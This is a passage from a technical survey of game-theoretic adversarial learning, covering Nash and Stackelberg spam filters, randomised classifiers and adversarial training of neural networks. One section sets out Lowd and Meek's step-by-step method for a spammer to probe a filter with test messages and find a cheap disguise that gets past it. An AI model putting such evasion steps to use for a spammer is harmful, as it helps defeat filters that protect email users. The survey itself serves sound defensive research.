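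The game filters outperformed the other filters with these rough values, so a precise estimate seems unnecessary. But ρ₊₁ had the same value for mailing lists in 1999 and a commercial provider in 2010, so it looks more like a general setting for caution than a spammer's cost.

### Anticipation or general caution?

The spammers in these collections were responding to the filters people used at the time, not to the researchers' filters. So a filter may do better on later mail because its model of the spammer correctly predicted how spammers respond to filters of its kind, or simply because it relies less on details of the old mail. Stronger regularisation (a larger penalty on the weights) can also reduce that reliance, without any model of a spammer.

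The linear Stackelberg filter gives some reason to suspect the simpler explanation. With the hinge loss, its uniform shift in scores makes it almost the same as the support vector machine with uneven margins, which comes from a 2003 paper on sorting Chinese documents and involves no attacker. Brückner and Scheffer's experiments used the logistic loss, but the shift is the same, and the filter beat ordinary logistic regression 48–6. Neither study compared its filters with the uneven-margins method or with an ordinary filter that had a lower threshold for blocking.

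There is also evidence against this explanation. In 2012 the researchers also tuned the ordinary filters' penalties on mail newer than the training sample, so those filters could have used stronger regularisation if it had helped on that mail, yet they still performed worse than the equilibrium filters. The researchers did not test the ordinary filters with the penalty that would have worked best one or two years later, which tuning on the held-out mail may not have found.

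Cao and colleagues evaluated the 2011 model by training filters on one of four public email collections (TREC 2006, TREC 2007, Enron-Spam and Ling-Spam) and testing them on all four. The other three collections contain different people's mail, and their spammers were not responding to the filter, so the changes in the data were closer to pure drift. The table gives average accuracy for the versions with logistic loss, calculated from the paper's results.

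| Filter | Tested on the same collection | Tested on the other collections |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logistic regression | 94% | 54% |
| Stackelberg | 95% | 72% |

Training a filter against a hypothetical spammer hardly changed its performance on email from the same collection, but made a large difference on email from a different one. Such training can therefore also help a filter cope with changes that aren't spammers' reactions to it.

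The comparison exaggerates the effect, however. Cao and colleagues ran the ordinary filters with a software package's default settings, and these filters often gave almost every message the same label. After training on TREC 2007, which is mostly spam, logistic regression labelled nearly all of Ling-Spam as spam, so it was right about only 17% of the messages, roughly the share of spam in that collection. The package normally adds a constant to every score, which can adjust for the share of spam in the training mail, but the game filters' formula has no such constant. After training on Enron-Spam, which is about half spam, the game filter's lead on the other collections was only about 8 percentage points, compared with 25 after training on TREC 2007. Some of the gain probably comes from leaving out the constant and not from the game.

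### Later tests on email and reviews

In 2024, Benfield and colleagues compared their model, in which the attacker chooses how often each word appears, with logistic regression and the 2011 Stackelberg filter. They used 68,338 emails from the TREC collections, dating back to 1993, and about 3.2 million real and fake Amazon reviews of mobile phones and accessories from 1998 to 2014. They trained on the 2,000 oldest items in each set, using the 1,000 most common words as features, and tested on each later year separately.

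They objected to F-measure because the share of spam changes from year to year and a filter can score well by blocking too much. Their alternative, P₄, also rewards a filter for letting legitimate mail through:

P₄ = 4 · TP · TN / [ 4 · TP · TN + (TP + TN)(FP + FN) ]

TP is the number of spam messages caught, TN the number of legitimate messages delivered, FP the number of legitimate messages blocked, and FN the number of spam messages missed. A filter that blocks everything has a TN of zero, so it scores 0 no matter how much of the mail is spam.

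Benfield and colleagues reported the scores only in plots by year. On email up to 2001, their filter did no better than logistic regression and generally did worse. In later years it did noticeably better than logistic regression, and from 2003 it also beat the 2011 filter with at least one setting. On Amazon reviews, the 2011 filter was better from 2004 to 2006. From 2007 their filter matched or beat it with at least one setting, and from 2012 to 2014 it did so with every setting.

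The settings were seven amounts of generated spam, from 5% to 25% of the real spam in the training sample. Picking the best of the seven after seeing the results favours the new filter, because a learner would have to choose before the later mail arrived. The smallest amounts, 5% and 7.5%, did best in both experiments, and 25% was the worst for email in every year but one. Here too, preparing for a stronger attacker than the real one made the filter less accurate.

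Benfield and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2025 with BERT features and their limit on the attacker's changes. The 2011 filter beat logistic regression on email in many test years but struggled to do so on Amazon reviews. The researchers suggest its squared distance suits BERT's features poorly. Their new filter beat logistic regression in every test year on both datasets, but they again reported the best of several settings for each year.

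The typical gain was small. Benfield and colleagues ran the new filter from 100 random starting points and measured how far its median yearly scores were from those of logistic regression. The largest distance, taken over all the years together, was about 0.02, so the median score was better by at most that much in any year.

Logistic regression with BERT features got worse over time on email but not on Amazon reviews, possibly because fake reviewers changed their methods less than spammers did. But the new filter did better on the reviews too, so its advantage there may have little to do with anticipating an attacker.

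### Whether any provider used them

The nearest thing to evidence of practical use is a remark in Brückner's doctoral thesis. STRATO, a German company, financed his research through a joint project on spam filtering. He writes that the project allowed him to "translate my findings into practice", and he thanks STRATO's developers for their patience while he implemented his algorithms. He does not say there which algorithms these were or whether they ever filtered customers' mail. They may not have been the game filters, since the thesis also covers methods for ordinary shifts in the data.

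None of these studies reports a trial on live mail, and there is no clear evidence that any provider has deployed a Nash or Stackelberg filter, though one could have done so quietly. The German Research Foundation's summary of the researchers' project, which ran from 2010 to 2019, reports that game-trained filters stay accurate for longer but calls the methods "not immediately practical for large data sets". The next stage of the project was to look for versions that could run in parallel on many processors.

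## Attackers who move first, know less or face a randomised filter

In the prediction games, the filter moves first or both sides move at once. In practice the spammer often seems to move first. A new campaign starts, customers complain, and the provider retrains its filter. Liu and Chawla (2009), in *A game theoretical model for adversarial learning*, modelled this order as a Stackelberg game with the attacker as leader. Even the linear version is NP-hard, so they applied local search, which may miss the best solution, to real spam. Liu and Chawla (2010), in *Mining Adversarial Patterns via Regularized Loss Minimization*, switched to convex losses and looked for a combination of filter weights and data changes that neither side would want to alter. The resulting filters were more robust to later manipulation of the data.

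### Choosing features that will last

Kantarcioglu and colleagues also let the attacker lead, but they wanted to know which features a filter should rely on in the long run. In their game, the spammer picks one rule, T, for altering all its messages. The learner sees the altered spam and then picks a filter. Its best response is the usual rule, applied to the altered spam: block a message when the odds that it is spam exceed a threshold set by the penalties for the two kinds of error. The spammer can predict this response, so it chooses the T that earns the most from messages that still get through. Each of these earns 1 − a · (total change in the features), where a is the rate at which changes weaken the sales pitch.

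There is no formula for the best T. Kantarcioglu and colleagues searched for it by simulated annealing, a random search that sometimes accepts a worse solution to escape a local optimum. They estimated the profit from each T by drawing random messages. Their simulation had six features, with a bell-shaped distribution for each class. The table gives the spammer's average profit per message.

| Cost of a false positive ÷ cost of a missed spam | Spam left unchanged | Best T found, a = 0 | Best T found, a = 0.2 | Best T found, a = 0.7 |
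|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.193 | 0.495 | 0.204 | 0.196 |
| 2 | 0.310 | 0.843 | 0.316 | 0.313 |
| 10 | 0.610 | 0.983 | 0.625 | 0.623 |

When the spammer can change its messages without penalty, it makes them look like legitimate mail and most of them get through, unless the two kinds of error count equally. Even a modest penalty for changes removes nearly all of this gain, and the spammer then does best by barely changing its messages.

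This suggests judging a feature by how well it works after the spammer has responded. Suppose a test based on words catches 95% of today's spam, and a test based on the sending computer catches 70%. The spammer earns 1 for each delivered message, and pays 0.1 to reword a message or 0.8 to find a computer with a clean record. Against the word test, the spammer earns 0.05 per message by doing nothing and 0.9 by rewording, so they reword everything and the test becomes useless. Against the computer test, they earn 0.3 by doing nothing and 0.2 by switching computers, so they do nothing and the test keeps catching 70%. As a real example, Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues note that blocking senders by network address and stopping home computers from sending mail directly reduced the share of spam in 2005, while people were still debating whether filtering by content worked. The journal article *Classifier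 evaluation and attribute selection against active adversaries* (Kantarcıoğlu, Xi and Clifton, 2010) developed the approach further.

Brückner and Scheffer argued that if the spammer discloses its change first, the learner has only an ordinary fitting problem, which it can solve by training on the altered mail. The game of Kantarcioglu and colleagues supports this, since the learner's best response there is the standard rule for two known distributions. But the argument covers only the filter's weights. A provider can retrain weights overnight, whereas collecting a new kind of feature may take months of engineering. The learner therefore has to choose its features before the spammer moves, even if it sets the weights afterwards, and it needs to predict the spammer's response to choose them well.

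### Learning about a filter by sending it mail

Dalvi and colleagues had assumed that the spammer knows every weight in the filter. Lowd and Meek instead studied a spammer who has to experiment. The spammer starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it accepts, and can send any other message to a test account to see whether it arrives. The spammer also has an ideal message and a cost for each change to it. The task, which Lowd and Meek call *adversarial classifier reverse engineering*, is to find the lowest-cost message that the filter accepts, or one within a fixed factor of that cost. This doesn't require learning the whole filter, but the number of test messages may grow only polynomially with the number of features and the length of the filter's description.

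If features can take any numerical value and the filter is linear, the spammer can proceed as follows:

1. Start with the blocked message and change one feature at a time to match the accepted one. When the filter's decision flips, the last feature changed must have a nonzero weight.
2. Adjust that feature by repeated halving until the message is almost exactly on the threshold.
3. Move the feature one unit away from the threshold. Then vary each of the other features in turn until the decision flips. A feature that needs to move only half a unit has twice the weight.
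4. Go back to the ideal message and change only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost, until the filter accepts the message.

This gets as close to the lowest possible cost as the spammer likes.

Words are harder because they are either present or absent, which rules out small adjustments. Lowd and Meek prove that deciding whether a given word can affect the filter's decision is NP-complete. Yet if every change counts equally, the spammer can still find a message that passes the filter with at most twice the minimum number of changes. The spammer starts with the accepted message and lists how it differs from the ideal one. They then undo any change, or replace any two changes with a single new one, if the filter still accepts the result. They stop when neither step works.

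In the earlier example, the gap is 3 and changes A, B and C gain 3, 2 and 1. Suppose there is also a change D that gains 0.5, and the spammer doesn't know any of these numbers but has an accepted message containing B, C and D. Dropping D leaves a gain of 3, so the message still gets through, but dropping B or C as well gets it blocked. The spammer then replaces B and C with A, which also gains 3, so the message gets through with only one change.

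The factor of two comes from a counting argument. Suppose the best disguise has m changes and the spammer is stuck with more than 2m. It can't drop any of them, so without any one change the others gain less than the gap. At least 2m others remain, enough to form m pairs, so some pair must gain less than 1/m of the gap. But the m changes in the best disguise close the whole gap, so at least one of them gains 1/m of it or more. Swapping that change for the weak pair would have worked, so the spammer wasn't stuck after all. (The full proof also deals with changes that the two disguises share.)

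Lowd and Meek tried a faster version of this search on their two Hotmail filters, with 1,000 runs for each filter and word list. The table gives the median results.

| Words the spammer could use | Filter | Words changed | Cost ÷ lowest possible cost | Test messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23,000 from a dictionary | Naive Bayes | 23 | 1.136 | 261,000 |
| 23,000 from a dictionary | Logistic regression | 10 | 1.167 | 119,000 |
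| 1,000 most common | Naive Bayes | 34 | 1.105 | 25,000 |
| 1,000 most common | Logistic regression | 12 | 1.108 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 random | Naive Bayes | 31 | 1.120 | 23,000 |
| 1,000 random | Logistic regression | 12 | 1.158 | 9,000 |

No disguise had a cost of more than 1.5 times the minimum. The medians exclude the runs in which the spammer never found a word that flipped the decision, which were 16.3% of those against naive Bayes and 27.6% of those against logistic regression. Lowd and Meek expect that a real spammer would succeed in most of these cases by starting from a different pair of messages.

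So the assumption of complete knowledge, though false, doesn't exaggerate the threat from a patient spammer much, because ten thousand test messages are few for someone who sends millions. But the filter has to stay the same during the tests, and Lowd and Meek left open whether what a spammer learns would help against a frequently retrained filter.

### A learner unsure of the spammer's costs

The learner can't test the spammer in the same way, by trying a thousand filters and watching the responses, and Brückner and colleagues could learn almost nothing about the right value of ρ₊₁ from old mail. One solution is a *Bayesian game*, in which the learner doesn't know which of several types of attacker it faces but has a probability for each. It chooses the filter with the best average result over all the types, each of which plays its own best response.

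In the small game of strict and tolerant filters, committing to the tolerant filter gave the learner a payoff of 3, or only 1 if disguise was easier than the learner thought. Suppose the learner gives probability q to disguise being easier. The tolerant filter then has an average payoff of 3(1 − q) + q = 3 − 2q, and the strict filter has a payoff of 2 either way. The learner should choose the tolerant filter if q is below one half, so it doesn't need to know the spammer's costs exactly.

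According to Naveiro and colleagues, only Großhans and colleagues (2013) had previously tried to relax the assumption of common knowledge in this literature. They used a Bayesian game for regression, in which the learner predicts a number rather than a class. But a standard Bayesian game still assumes that both players know the probabilities of the types, so it still requires some common knowledge. To avoid this assumption altogether, Naveiro and colleagues used *adversarial risk analysis*, which Rios Insua and others had proposed in 2009. It advises only one side, in this case the learner. The learner treats the spammer's move as a random event and works out its probability by modelling the spammer's decision, including its own uncertainty about that decision.

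The 2004 sum over the possible originals of a message x′ now gains a weight for each original:

P(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x becomes x′) · P(x | spam), over all x that could become x′

The rest of the calculation stays the same.

To estimate each P(x becomes x′), the learner puts itself in the spammer's place. If the spammer thinks the filter will block x′ with probability b, then sending x′ is worth

b · (payoff if blocked) + (1 − b) · (payoff if delivered)

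where both payoffs include the cost of the changes. The learner knows neither the payoffs nor b, so it draws them at random from distributions that express its own uncertainty. It finds the spammer's best move for each draw and counts how often that move is x′. If 800 draws out of 1,000 lead from x to x′, P(x becomes x′) is 0.8.

In the two-word example, the 2004 filter was designed for a spammer who always adds "meeting" and "agenda", so it blocked only the version with both words. Suppose the learner now assumes that the spammer adds the missing words with probability 0.8 and otherwise sends the message unchanged.

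| Version of the pitch | Share of this spam, 2004 filter | Share with 80% confidence | New gap | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither word | 0% | 17.1% | 2.5 | Block |
| "meeting" only | 0% | 0.9% | −0.4 | Accept |
| "agenda" only | 0% | 1.9% | 0.3 | Block |
| Both words | 100% | 80.1% | 4.1 | Block |

Allowing for a small chance that a spammer won't disguise a message fixes the 2004 filter's worst flaw, because the filter no longer treats an undisguised pitch as proof that the message is legitimate. The version with only "meeting" still gets through, but it was rare in spam to begin with.

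This takes more computation. The 2004 shortcuts relied on the spammer never making unnecessary changes, but a spammer with mistaken beliefs about the filter may well make them, so the learner must consider every original that could have become x′. If the spammer adds at most two words, a message with 50 different words has 1,275 possible originals besides itself, and each needs its own set of draws. The distributions are also the learner's guesses. The method makes the filter less brittle when those guesses are somewhat off, but it adds no information about spammers.

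### Choosing between filters at random

Against a fixed filter, the spammer changes its message just enough to score below the threshold, so a slightly lower threshold would catch it. But if the learner keeps that lower threshold, the spammer changes the message slightly more and gets through again. If the learner instead picks the threshold at random for each message, the spammer has no score just below the threshold that it can rely on to get through.

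*Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings* (Vorobeychik and Li, 2014) gives another reason to randomise. It proves that if a learner can efficiently learn a filter from data, an attacker who sees enough of the filter's decisions can efficiently learn it too. Better learning algorithms therefore also help the attacker. But if the learner switches at random between two filters, the attacker can't predict every decision, however much data they collect.

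They then asked how often to use each filter. Let Δ be the share of messages on which the two filters disagree, and p the probability of using filter 1. In a *targeted* attack, the attacker crafts a message to get past one of the filters. The message always succeeds if the learner happens to use that filter, and succeeds with probability 1 − Δ if it uses the other. The attacker's overall chance is then

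aiming at filter 1: 1 − Δ + pΔ

aiming at filter 2: 1 − pΔ

The attacker aims at whichever filter gives it the better chance, so the learner should make the two chances equal by setting p to one half, even if one filter is much more accurate. The attack then succeeds with probability 1 − Δ/2. But good filters seldom disagree. Two filters that each misclassify 5% of messages can disagree on at most 10% of them, so a targeted attack still succeeds at least 95% of the time.

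In an *indiscriminate* attack, the attacker can't choose its messages as carefully. In the simplest version, the attack spoils a fixed share of the learner's decisions, whichever filter the learner uses. The choice of filter affects only the remaining decisions, so the learner should usually use the more accurate filter every time. An even mix of the two can still be better if the less accurate filter is much harder to attack. Vorobeychik and Li think spam tends to be indiscriminate, while deceptive emails written for one victim tend to be targeted. If so, switching between two filters does little against bulk spam.

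### Random thresholds

Vorobeychik and Li took the two filters as given. Dritsoula and colleagues started with every possible classifier and worked out which ones a learner would use in equilibrium. In their game, an attacker chooses a behaviour v and earns a reward R(v), even if the learner detects it, but detection costs it c_d:

attacker: R(v) − c_d if detected, R(v) if not

learner: −(attacker's payoff) − [(1 − p)/p] · c_fa · (share of honest users flagged)

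Here p is the probability that a user is an attacker, and c_fa is the cost of a false alarm. Dritsoula and colleagues say that their model doesn't fit ordinary spam filtering, because a blocked spam earns nothing. It better fits the case of an email provider looking for spammers among its own customers, because the spam has already gone out and earned something by the time the provider decides whether to close the account.

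With 20 possible behaviours there are 2²⁰ classifiers, or more than a million. Dritsoula and colleagues prove that the learner can do equally well with only 21 of them, which are thresholds on the attacker's reward. Each flags every behaviour that would earn an attacker at least some amount t, and the highest threshold flags nobody. The proof uses the fact that payoffs depend only on how likely the learner is to flag each behaviour. In equilibrium, this likelihood never falls as the reward rises among behaviours that honest users also show, and a learner can produce any such pattern by drawing t at random.

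Suppose a customer can send a low or a high volume of mail, and a spammer gains 1 from a low volume and 3 from a high one. One customer in five is a spammer, and 10% of honest customers send a high volume. A spammer loses 5 if detected, and the provider loses 5 for each false alarm. The payoffs below are per spammer and assume the spammer plays its best response.

| Provider's rule | Spammer's best volume | Spammer's payoff | Provider's payoff |
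|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nobody | High | 3 | −3 |
| Flag high volume | Low | 1 | −3 |
| Flag high volume 40% of the time, otherwise nobody | Either | 1 | −1.8 |

Flagging everyone would be far worse, at −18. The two fixed rules are equally bad. With no flagging, spammers send as much as they can. If high volume is always flagged, spammers send less, and the provider closes only honest customers' accounts.

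The figure of 40% makes the spammer indifferent. A high volume earns 2 more than a low one, and a 40% chance of losing 5 costs exactly 2. The provider must be indifferent too, or it would stop randomising. Among every 100 customers, 8 honest ones send a high volume, so it breaks even on flagging if 8 of the 20 spammers do the same. In equilibrium, therefore, spammers choose the high volume 40% of the time as well. (The two figures match only because of the numbers in the example.)

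The general solution has the same structure. If the rewards in increasing order are r₁, r₂ and so on, then apart from the ends of the range in use,

probability of using threshold rᵢ = (rᵢ − rᵢ₋₁) / c_d

probability that an attacker chooses reward rᵢ = [(1 − p)/p] · (c_fa / c_d) · P(rᵢ | honest)

The attacker copies the behaviour of honest users, but only over the most profitable part of their range. The learner's thresholds depend on how profitable a behaviour is, whereas an ordinary filter's depend only on how typical the behaviour is of attackers. Dritsoula and colleagues conclude that a filter with a boundary of fixed shape, such as logistic regression, will fall short however well its owner trains it, unless the attacker's rewards happen to follow that shape.

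Each player has the same best responses in this game as in a zero-sum game, which makes it possible to find all the equilibria in polynomial time. Dalvi and colleagues had expected equilibria in their game to be intractable. However, the time is polynomial in the number of different rewards, not in the number of features. If the features record whether each of 500 words appears in a message, the method is practical only if most of the possible messages fall into a manageable number of reward levels.

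The equivalence also guarantees the learner its equilibrium payoff whatever the attacker does. In the example, the provider gets −1.8 against either volume, so it could publish the 40% figure without lowering its payoff, as long as it kept each draw secret. The order of moves and the spammer's knowledge of the rule then no longer matter. The learner still needs to know R and c_d to work out the probabilities.

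Dritsoula and colleagues also simulated a learner who adds a second feature to detect network intruders. The learner's payoff rose most while the attacker was unaware of the new feature. Once both sides knew about it, the learner still gained from it, but much less. This result supports the advice to judge features by their performance in equilibrium.

### Random weights

Rota Bulò, Biggio and colleagues (2016), in *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning*, added randomness to the Nash prediction game itself. They considered Stackelberg models too pessimistic about what attackers know. In their game, the learner draws each weight from a normal distribution whose mean and spread it chooses. The data generator does the same for each feature of each message. Each player minimises the expected value of its own objective function. Rota Bulò and colleagues also use extragradient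 descent to search for the equilibrium.

This game always has at least one equilibrium, and, as in the 2012 game, strong enough penalties can make it unique. Brückner and colleagues had treated uniqueness as essential for rational play, but Rota Bulò and colleagues gave it up. They argue that stronger penalties would weaken one or both players in the simulated contest, and that a learner who trains against a weak attacker gets a filter that is too easy to evade.

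The randomised filter was tested on TREC 2007 email with 1,000 words as features. The attacker knew the filter completely and could add or remove a limited number of words, choosing those with the largest weights. Each method was scored by the share of spam it caught when it blocked 1% of legitimate mail. Without an attack, all the methods did about equally well. As the attacker changed more words, the randomised filter and the support vector machine for invariances caught more spam than an ordinary support vector machine, but the Nash support vector machine of 2012 did not.

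Randomisation may have had little to do with this improvement. The support vector machine for invariances isn't random, and it improved too. Rota Bulò and colleagues attribute both results to more even weights, which force a spammer to change more words to lower a message's score by the same amount. They also kept the variance of the randomised filter's weights very low, at no more than 0.001, and left open how the filter's robustness relates to its use of probability distributions. A fixed filter with equally even weights might have done as well.

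## Adversarial training of neural networks as a related game

Nearly all the filters discussed so far were linear classifiers. In the 2010s, a similar contest arose over neural networks, which pass an input through several layers of weighted sums with a nonlinear step after each. A network that labels a photograph correctly may mislabel it after someone changes each pixel by an amount too small to see. Researchers call the altered photograph an *adversarial example*. The standard defence is *adversarial training*, in which the learner trains the network on inputs altered, within a fixed limit, to raise the network's loss as much as possible. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) wrote this as a single optimisation problem in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, and their formulation became the usual starting point for later work.

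### The two problems side by side

Let θ be the network's parameters, L(θ, x, y) its loss on an input x with true class y, and ε the most by which the attacker may change any pixel. With n training examples, the learner's problem is

minimise over θ: (1/n) Σ [ largest value of L(θ, xᵢ′, yᵢ) over all xᵢ′ within ε of xᵢ ]

The 2011 problem of Brückner and Scheffer, leaving out the rule for ties, is

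minimise over w: Σ aᵢ · ℓ₋₁(w·xᵢ′, yᵢ) + (ρ₋₁ / 2) · ‖w‖²

where the xᵢ′ minimise Σ bᵢ · ℓ₊₁(w·xᵢ′, yᵢ) + (ρ₊₁ / 2n) · Σ ‖xᵢ′ − xᵢ‖²

| | Stackelberg prediction game | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Linear, with weights w | Neural network, with parameters θ |
| Attacker's aim | Minimise its own loss ℓ₊₁ | Maximise the learner's loss L |
| Changes to the data | Any size, with a growing penalty | Free up to ε, impossible beyond it |
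| Best response | Exact | Approximate, from a few gradient steps |
| Importance of each example | Can differ between the players | The same for both |

In both problems the learner commits first, and the attacker sees the classifier before altering any inputs. In adversarial training the attacker also gains exactly what the learner loses, which makes it a zero-sum Stackelberg game. No tie-breaking rule is needed, because altered inputs that are equally good for the attacker cause the learner the same loss.

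The spam model closest to adversarial training is the 2011 model with a worst-case data generator, whose loss was the negative of the filter's. Brückner and Scheffer replaced that generator's penalty with a limit on how far it could move the data. Adversarial training is the same problem as theirs if the network is a single linear layer with hinge loss and a penalty on its weights, and the limit applies to Euclidean distance.

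The match with the original game is less exact, because an attacker under a penalty moves further when the weights are larger. Mądry and colleagues also limit each pixel separately, which gives the attacker more room than the same limit on straight-line distance. With weights of 1.6 and −1.2, a straight-line limit of 0.25 lets the attacker lower a spam message's score by 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. If each feature can move by 0.25, the attacker can lower it by 0.25 × (1.6 + 1.2) = 0.7.

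### No formula for the best response

The attacker in the 2011 game had a simple best response because a linear filter's score changes at the same rate wherever the message is. In a neural network, the rate depends on the input. For example, a network with one input and two hidden units can compute max(0, x) + max(0, −x), which equals |x|. If an attacker who wants a high score can move x by up to 0.5 from its original value of 0.1, the best choice is x = 0.6, with a score of 0.6. But an attacker who starts searching at −0.2 and takes only small steps that raise the score ends at −0.4, with a score of 0.4. If the original value were 0, there would be two best responses, 0.5 and −0.5.

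A neural network's loss is generally not convex in its parameters or its input. The theorem that gave the attacker a unique best response therefore no longer applies. The 2012 Nash uniqueness theorem doesn't apply either, since it requires each player's cost function to be convex in that player's own move. The reduction to one level is also unavailable, because it relied on every message moving along the same vector w.

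Mądry and colleagues therefore search for a good attack with *projected gradient descent*:

1. Start from a random point within the limit.
2. Move every pixel by a small fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Return any pixel that has gone beyond the limit to the nearest permitted value, and repeat.

To see how much this search misses, they ran it from 100,000 starting points for each of five images. The resulting local maxima were far apart but had very similar losses, with no extreme outliers. This suggests that a different starting point would seldom lead gradient methods to a much better attack, though there may still be isolated maxima that such methods never reach. Under the strongest attacks they tried, their networks correctly classified 89% of handwritten digits from the MNIST collection and 46% of small photographs from the ten-class CIFAR-10 collection.

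### Networks of a fixed size

Gao, Liu and Yu (2022) prove in *Achieve Optimal Adversarial Accuracy for Adversarial Deep Learning using Stackelberg Game* that a best network nevertheless exists when the width and depth are fixed, every parameter lies between −E and E, and the loss is continuous. The worst-case loss then varies continuously with the parameters, so it has a minimum on the closed and bounded set of allowed parameters. Adversarial training is meant to find the network at this minimum, which forms a Stackelberg equilibrium with the attacker's best response to it. The theorem doesn't show how to find this network or whether it is unique.

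Gao and colleagues also state a stronger result for the margin loss, which is the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the right one. They state that the equilibrium network under this loss has the highest *adversarial accuracy* of all networks with the same structure. Adversarial accuracy is the share of inputs that a network classifies correctly whatever permitted change the attacker makes.

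This isn't true in general. Suppose a single-layer network has one input x, two classes, and weights and biases between −1 and 1. Two examples of class 1 have inputs 1 and 0.8, one example of class 2 has input 0, and the attacker can shift each input by 0.1. The network chooses class 1 if its score for class 1 minus its score for class 2 is positive. Adversarial training makes this difference 2x + 2, which gives the lowest possible average loss, −1.67. But this is positive for all three examples, so the network misclassifies the class 2 example. With a difference of 2x − 0.8, the network would classify all three correctly under any permitted change, but its average loss would be higher, at −0.73.

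The proof correctly shows that an attacker who maximises the margin loss causes as many errors as possible. It then assumes that a learner who minimises the average margin loss also minimises errors, but such a learner can misclassify one example to gain confidence on others.

Gao and colleagues also compare orders of moves for a finite training set. The learner's loss is highest when it moves first, lowest when the attacker moves first, and in between when both move at once and may randomise, although two of these losses can be equal. As in the zero-sum version of the game of strict and tolerant filters, committing to a fixed classifier never helps the learner.

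Athanasakos and Perlaza (2024), in *Leveraging Noisy Observations in Zero-Sum Games*, study a case between simultaneous play and perfect observation, in abstract games with finitely many moves. The leader draws its move at random from a known distribution, and the follower sees the draw with noise. At equilibrium, the leader loses at least as much as in simultaneous play and at most as much as when the follower sees a fixed move perfectly. An attacker who has probed a classifier without learning it exactly is in a position similar to the follower's.

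Gao and colleagues trained two small networks against attacks, then retrained them on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, changing the parameters by at most 3%. The retraining recovered some of the ordinary accuracy that the better network had lost in adversarial training, raising it from 72.2% to 75.4%, while its adversarial accuracy stayed at 40.1%. They credit Dalvi and colleagues with the first game-theoretic study of adversarial learning, but don't cite Brückner's work.

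### Fixed classifiers and random ones

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, asked whether the game has an equilibrium when both players move simultaneously. In their game, the attacker can move each input up to a fixed distance, and the learner can use any two-class classifier that gives each input a continuous score and labels it by the score's sign. They also penalise the attacker for either the share of inputs it changes or the average distance it moves them, much like a transformation cost. With either penalty, the game has no Nash equilibrium in deterministic strategies.

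The reason resembles the flaw in the 2004 aware filter. If the spammer alters every message it can get past the filter, the learner should accept any message that still scores just above the threshold, but then the spammer no longer needs to alter such messages.

Without the penalty, an equilibrium can exist. In a one-dimensional example with two bell-shaped classes, the attacker pushes every input towards the boundary, even where this changes no decision. The learner then cannot improve by moving the boundary. Pinot and colleagues call this equilibrium trivial because it depends on an attacker who is indifferent to making useless changes.

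Pinot and colleagues also prove that, for any fixed classifier, some random mixture of classifiers has a better worst-case guarantee. On CIFAR-10, their mixture reached 55% accuracy under a gradient attack adapted to it, compared with 42% for adversarial training. Under a second kind of attack, the figures were 53% and 35%. These results are from 2020, and stronger attacks might lower the figures. They note that adaptive attacks had defeated earlier defences that combined several classifiers by voting.

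*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) studies a game in which the attacker can randomise too. In its example, half of all inputs belong to class −1 and are at the point 0. The other half belong to class +1 and are split equally between the points −1 and 1. The attacker can move any input by up to 1, and the learner has two classifiers. The left classifier assigns class +1 only below −½, and the right one only above ½. The attacker can fool both classifiers on every class +1 input by moving it to 0. The table gives the error rate for each way of attacking the class −1 inputs.

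| Learner's choice | Attacker moves them to −1 | Attacker moves them to 1 | Attacker picks a side at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left classifier | 1 | ½ | ¾ |
| Right classifier | ½ | 1 | ¾ |
| Either, at random | ¾ | ¾ | ¾ |

If both players randomise evenly, neither can gain by changing its own move, so this is an equilibrium in random strategies. (A learner who could also assign everything to class +1 would get only half the inputs wrong, so the example depends on there being just two classifiers.)

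Meunier and colleagues prove a general version for bounded losses that meet a mild continuity condition. Their theorem covers a direct count of errors and applies to neural networks. The lowest error rate that a randomising learner can guarantee equals the highest that a randomising attacker can guarantee without seeing the classifier. The order of moves therefore does not matter, as in the account-closing game of Dritsoula and colleagues, provided that each player keeps its random draws secret. Equilibria always exist at least approximately, so the learner can get as close as it likes to the best guarantee.

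Meunier and colleagues trained mixtures of up to four networks on CIFAR-10 with a heuristic version of their algorithm. Under attack, the mixtures were a little over one percentage point more accurate than networks from ordinary adversarial training, and they were no less accurate on unaltered images. Training took about four times as long with two networks and twelve times as long with four.

Both papers cite the 2011 Stackelberg game. Meunier and colleagues consider it too restricted because it relies on convex losses. They cite proofs that no convex loss is a good substitute for counting errors under attack, though other researchers have since challenged those proofs.

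### Taking turns

In adversarial training, the attacker and the learner often take turns. The attacker alters the data in response to the latest classifier, and the learner then fits a new classifier to the altered data. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, showed that this procedure can fail to converge even with a linear classifier. Their learner minimizes hinge loss plus a penalty on the weights. The features are independent within each class, and each feature's mean in one class is the negative of its mean in the other.

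Suppose a feature averages 0.01 in class +1 and −0.01 in class −1, and the attacker can shift it by 0.02. If the classifier gives the feature a positive weight, the attacker shifts the averages to −0.01 and 0.01. The learner fits this data and makes the weight negative. The attacker then shifts the feature the other way, to averages of 0.03 and −0.03, and the learner makes the weight positive. With enough features like this and a strong enough penalty on the weights, the classifier never converges. The "good" words of 2004 went in and out of use in a similar way.

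This game does have a Nash equilibrium, in which the attacker shifts the feature by only 0.01 and the learner gives it no weight. That shift makes the feature's average zero in both classes. Balcan and colleagues prove that every equilibrium has the same classifier, which ignores all features whose averages the attacker can shift to zero.

Pinot and colleagues found no equilibrium because their attacker incurs a transformation cost when it changes inputs. In the equilibrium of Balcan and colleagues, the attacker keeps altering a feature that the classifier ignores. With any transformation cost, the attacker would stop, and the learner would start using the feature again. Even a tiny cost can therefore determine whether an equilibrium in fixed moves exists.

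To reach the equilibrium, Balcan and colleagues substituted the attacker's best response into the learner's objective, as Brückner and Scheffer had done in 2011, and minimised the result. They first tested this method and alternating training on artificial data with 2,000 weak features and one strong feature that was right 70% of the time. Alternating training produced a classifier with 100% accuracy on unaltered data and 0% under attack, while the substitution method scored 70% on both. On images of the digits 0 and 1, after ten rounds, accuracy under attack was about 20% with alternating training and 80% with substitution.

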